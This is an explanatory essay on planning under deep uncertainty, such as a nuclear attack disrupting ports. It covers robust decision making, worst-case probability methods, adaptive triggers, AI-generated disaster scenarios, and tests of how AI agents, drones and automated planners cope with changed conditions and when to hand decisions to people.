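Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems with far more than two scenarios. Analysts simulate a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for conditions that the failures share, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again. Planners consider probabilities at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify spending more.

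In the port example, the analysts would vary the cost of a shock as well as its probability. If plan B saves an amount S when a shock happens, it is worth choosing when p is above 10/(10 + S). With S at 800, that threshold is 1.2%. If the shock were ten times milder, the threshold would be 11%, and if it were ten times worse, 0.12%. A company that knows the damage only to within a factor of ten therefore gains little from a precise probability.

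In a 2010 study, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's existing water plan became very expensive when, at the same time, precipitation fell sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Plans that the agency could revise over time held up better. Lempert and Groves preferred a strategy that expanded groundwater storage and recycling early, then added efficiency measures and stormwater capture if monitoring pointed to shortages.

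These results come from simulated futures, so they depend on the ranges the analysts chose. The method also needs a model that can calculate what each plan would cost in each future. Such models exist for a water system, but nobody has a tested one for an economy after a nuclear attack.

### Guarding against the worst probability

Distributionally robust optimisation keeps probabilities but does not rely on a single estimate of them. For each plan, it finds the probability distribution that would make the expected cost highest, within a set U that the planner considers possible. It then picks the plan x for which this worst case is least bad:

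minimise over x: the maximum, over P in U, of E_P[cost(x)]

If U contains every shock probability from 0.1% to 4%, the worst case for both plans is 4%. Plan A then costs 40 on average and plan B about 18, so the method picks B. If the upper limit is 1% instead, A costs 10 and B about 12, so the method picks A.

Planners often build U from past data by including every distribution within a certain distance of the historical one. The choice of distance measure matters for unprecedented shocks because a common one, Kullback–Leibler divergence, lets planners change the weights on past outcomes but not add new ones. If the port has never closed, every distribution in the set gives closure a probability of zero.

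Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how much probability has to move and how far. If monthly cargo has always been 100, a distance of 1 allows up to a 1% chance of a fall to zero, or up to a 10% chance of a fall to 90. The company would choose A with a 1% chance of closure, and B with the 2% chance that a distance of 2 allows. The data contain no closures, so they are little help in choosing between the two distances.

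### Switching plans on a trigger

A company can change its plan as conditions change. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed a method for this called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and illustrated it with water management in the Netherlands. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and which other measures could then replace it. The resulting diagram looks like a metro map, with transfer stations where one route ends and others begin. Planners also choose signposts, which are the quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which they switch to a prepared alternative.

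A trigger has to leave enough time to act. If the sea is rising by 5 mm a year and a higher flood wall takes 15 years to build, work must start while the water is still 75 mm below the limit. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, includes regular reviews so that work can start in time. A 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

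A nuclear detonation might come without such notice, so the trigger could be the explosion itself. Planners would then need to have the alternative ready beforehand, and would benefit from not having to design it during the crisis. Suppose plan C is a contract to use the second port only when needed. It costs 4 in a normal year and, because switching takes time, 400 after a shock. C is the cheapest plan on average if the probability of a shock is between about 0.7% and 2.9%.

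False alarms can wipe out this advantage. The detector in the earlier example raised about 37 false alarms a century. If each one led to a switch that cost 10, C would cost 3.7 more in an average year, and either A or B would be cheaper at every probability. Requiring a second, independent detector to agree would cut false switches to about one every 2,700 years, but the company would have to wait for the second alarm.

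### Using AI to generate disasters

These methods need scenarios, and AI can supply ones missing from the historical record, such as the altered version of Hurricane Fiona described earlier. To create it, Hakim and Agrawal used a differentiable weather model, which lets a computer calculate how a small change anywhere in the starting weather would affect the forecast. They set a target of very low pressure at a point on the American coast two days later. The computer then adjusted the starting weather 1,000 times to get closer to that target, with a penalty for straying too far from the real conditions. The changes that mattered most were to the weather around the hurricane, not to the hurricane itself. The same method turned four other hurricanes into storms like Sandy.

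Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that the model they used for the search has a grid of about 300 km, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and that they don't know how much this affects the results. They also acknowledge that the method gives no probabilities. When they made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting weather, none produced a storm remotely like the one they had designed.

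In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Ian. They used an AI model that generates 66 hours of weather all at once, so they could fix the final moment and let the model fill in what came before. They generated 1,000 histories for each event.

The histories of Ian are the most useful for planning. All of them ended with landfall in South Carolina, but in 848 the storm hit Florida first, and in 99 it missed Florida. The tracking software could not find the storm at the start of the other 53. An emergency planner could use such a set to see which other places might need help before the final landfall.

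However, a generated history can be impossible. When Lin and colleagues asked the model to connect a Texas heatwave in August with a Texas freeze in February, it produced a 66-hour sequence from one to the other with no sign that anything was wrong. In the realistic cases, winds became too weak away from the fixed moment, and every history of the heatwave started too warm instead of heating up as the real one did. Lin and colleagues say that planners would probably need to run the generated starting conditions forward in a physics-based model to check that they lead to the disaster.

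Robust decision making can start without probabilities, so lacking them is less of a problem. Impossible scenarios are a bigger problem, particularly under minimax regret, where a single impossible disaster can determine the choice. Known physics can rule out impossible weather scenarios, but if a language model wrote 1,000 accounts of an economy after a nuclear attack, there would be no comparable way to check them.

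Such accounts could still help planners notice something they had overlooked, for example that both ports depend on the same fuel depot. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) argues that finding a danger everyone has ignored is worth far more than refining a probability by a few percentage points.

### Machines that meet new rules

Automated planners face the same problem when conditions change in the middle of a task. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on this from 2019 to 2023. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, AI has mastered games with fixed rules, such as chess and Go, but has difficulty adapting to the changing conditions that troops face. Ten teams built agents, and separate teams tested them on changes the builders had not seen.

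In one of the tests, the agent played Monopoly against three standard opponents. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports this independent evaluation of the researchers' own agent. Each trial had 100 games, and at some point the evaluators changed the rules or the board for the rest of the trial. The table shows some of the results. A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent noticed the change without first raising a false alarm.

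| Change | Correct detections | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Values such as rents (medium difficulty) | 90% | 94% |
| Positions and colour groups of properties (hard) | 32% | 82% |
| New kinds of property or action (hard) | 48% | 29% |

Detecting more changes did not mean winning more games. The agent missed most of the hard changes to the board but kept winning. It detected more of the hard changes to the kinds of property and action, but won only 29% of those games. The best rival team detected half as many of those changes and won 43%.

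The agent's design explains some of its resilience. It looked only one move ahead and calculated the value of each move from the current rents, prices and board positions, so its decisions adjusted automatically to many changes. It also rejected any move that could leave it unable to pay the highest rent it might face in the next round. Like plan B, that rule protects against both bad luck and unexpected changes.

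Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) draw similar lessons from the whole programme in *Introduction to open-world AI*. Good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, and identifying the kind of change did not help agents much either. However, the tests were mostly games, such as Monopoly, where an agent that loses can start again.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes another SAIL-ON test, in which an agent scored 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing, and 0.5 if it detected that conditions had changed and aborted. Under that rule, an agent should abort whenever it thinks its chance of success is below 50%. If failing would do much more harm than missing an opportunity, the reward for aborting should be higher.

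### Keeping a fallback within reach

Aborting is only possible if a safe option still exists. A drone that takes several seconds to analyse a strange object may have flown too close to avoid it by the time it decides. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a system that accounts for this delay:

1. A small, fast model compares each observation with a store of normal ones and flags anything unusual.
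2. A flag sends the observation to a slower language model, which decides whether it is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use.
3. While the language model is working, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback on offer, such as landing in a field or a car park. In practice, it usually slows down.

The researchers compared this system with two other planners in 500 simulated scenarios. With this system, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. It did so in 23% of scenarios with a planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger.

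The 100% figure measures whether the drone could carry out the decision, not whether the decision was right. In a separate test on text descriptions, GPT-4, the best language model in the study, was right 90% of the time about whether an unusual situation called for a fallback, but it missed 11% of the dangerous situations.

The safety guarantee also holds only if the answer arrives in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning took almost 19 seconds on average when the researchers timed it on drone hardware. At its usual speed, the simulated drone would fly about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 47 metres in 19. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but designers would still have to measure the delay and plan for it.

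The same principle applies to slower decisions. A shipping company that hears an unconfirmed report of an explosion at a port could slow its ships while they still have enough fuel to reach either of two other harbours. If the report is false, the company loses a few hours.

### AI agents whose surroundings change

Companies increasingly give language-model agents whole computer tasks, and recent tests suggest that the agents often fail when conditions change. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) began with tasks that GPT-5.5 could complete, then broke one assumption behind its solution. For example, they might make a folder read-only when the agent needed to save a file there. They kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 still solved it at least once.

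The average success rate of seven models on the main set of tasks fell from 84% to 53% when the tasks changed. A high score on the original tasks did not guarantee a small drop. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 95% to 62%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89% to 74%.

Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered about 72% of the lost performance, so most of the loss came from having to work out what had changed. Agents often noticed the change but did not revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok in only 47%. The weaker models tended to repeat the approach that had failed.

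When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of ordinary and altered tasks, its success rate on new altered tasks rose to 28%, compared with 11% after the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone. Its performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. They caution that they tested single, fairly simple changes, so the results don't show how agents would cope with several at once, such as the changes to suppliers, prices and communications that a nuclear detonation could cause.

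Other tests support the same conclusion in different settings. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), which uses household tasks, agents often made plausible first plans but struggled to revise them as they learned of new restrictions. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), hidden rules drifted, and agents had trouble both deciding when to investigate and updating their beliefs. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a puzzle in which hazards spread and the agent may suddenly be moved elsewhere, and argues that real deployments will require fast replanning and a safe fallback.

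### When to hand over to people

People often adapt well to new conditions. *NovPhy* (2023) tests physical reasoning with puzzles like those in Angry Birds, and human players scored above 80% in most of its 40 altered scenarios. But people are slow, and someone who has not been following events needs time to catch up. Handing a decision to a person makes sense when the expected reduction in mistakes outweighs the delay.

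Suppose that after a real shock an automated planner would make the wrong decision 40% of the time and a person 20% of the time, and that each mistake causes a loss of 1,000. Handing the decision to a person after a real shock then reduces the expected loss by 200. If only 3% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of a single detector, the reduction is just 6 per alarm, so handing over is worthwhile only if the delay causes a smaller loss than that. After a second independent alarm, the chance of a real shock is 97% and the reduction is 194.

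A sensible arrangement would therefore let the software take cheap, reversible steps after the first alarm, such as slowing ships or pausing automatic orders, and alert a person at the same time. Decisions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a supply contract, would wait for that person. If nobody answers, the software should keep these measures in place for as long as that is safe, then switch to the prepared fallback. The company has to set these rules beforehand, because software that gets the situation wrong may also be wrong about whether it needs help.

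Human control has a weakness too, because people also rely on forecasts. Zou and colleagues warn that decision-makers may treat a 3% chance as zero, and that a low forecast can encourage them to take more risks. They also describe leaders putting off a decision until a more reliable forecast arrives, by which time it may be too late. Zou and colleagues based these arguments on earlier research into how people handle risk and did not test them on users of AI forecasts.

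Rounding small probabilities down to zero is especially misleading when there are many of them. A company that faces 50 independent dangers, each with a 2% annual chance, has a 64% chance of suffering at least one in any given year. A manager who reads the 50 forecasts one at a time might prepare for none of the dangers.

A reassuring forecast can also lead people to prepare less, which can make the plan they based on it the wrong choice. Suppose the forecast probability of a port closure is 0.8%. Plan A costs 8 on average and plan B about 11.5, so the company reasonably chooses A. Because the forecast is low, its managers then run down their emergency stocks, which doubles the cost of a closure under plan A to 2,000. Plan A now costs 16 on average, so plan B would have been the better choice even though the forecast was exactly right.

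One precaution is to show the forecast next to the probability at which the decision would change. Readers are less likely to mistake the forecast for an all-clear if it says "0.8%, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.1% to 4%, and the second port is worth paying for above 1.2%" than if it says only "0.8%". The company would also need to recalculate the 1.2% threshold whenever its stocks, contracts or routes changed. With the emergency stocks gone, for example, the threshold would fall to about 0.6%.
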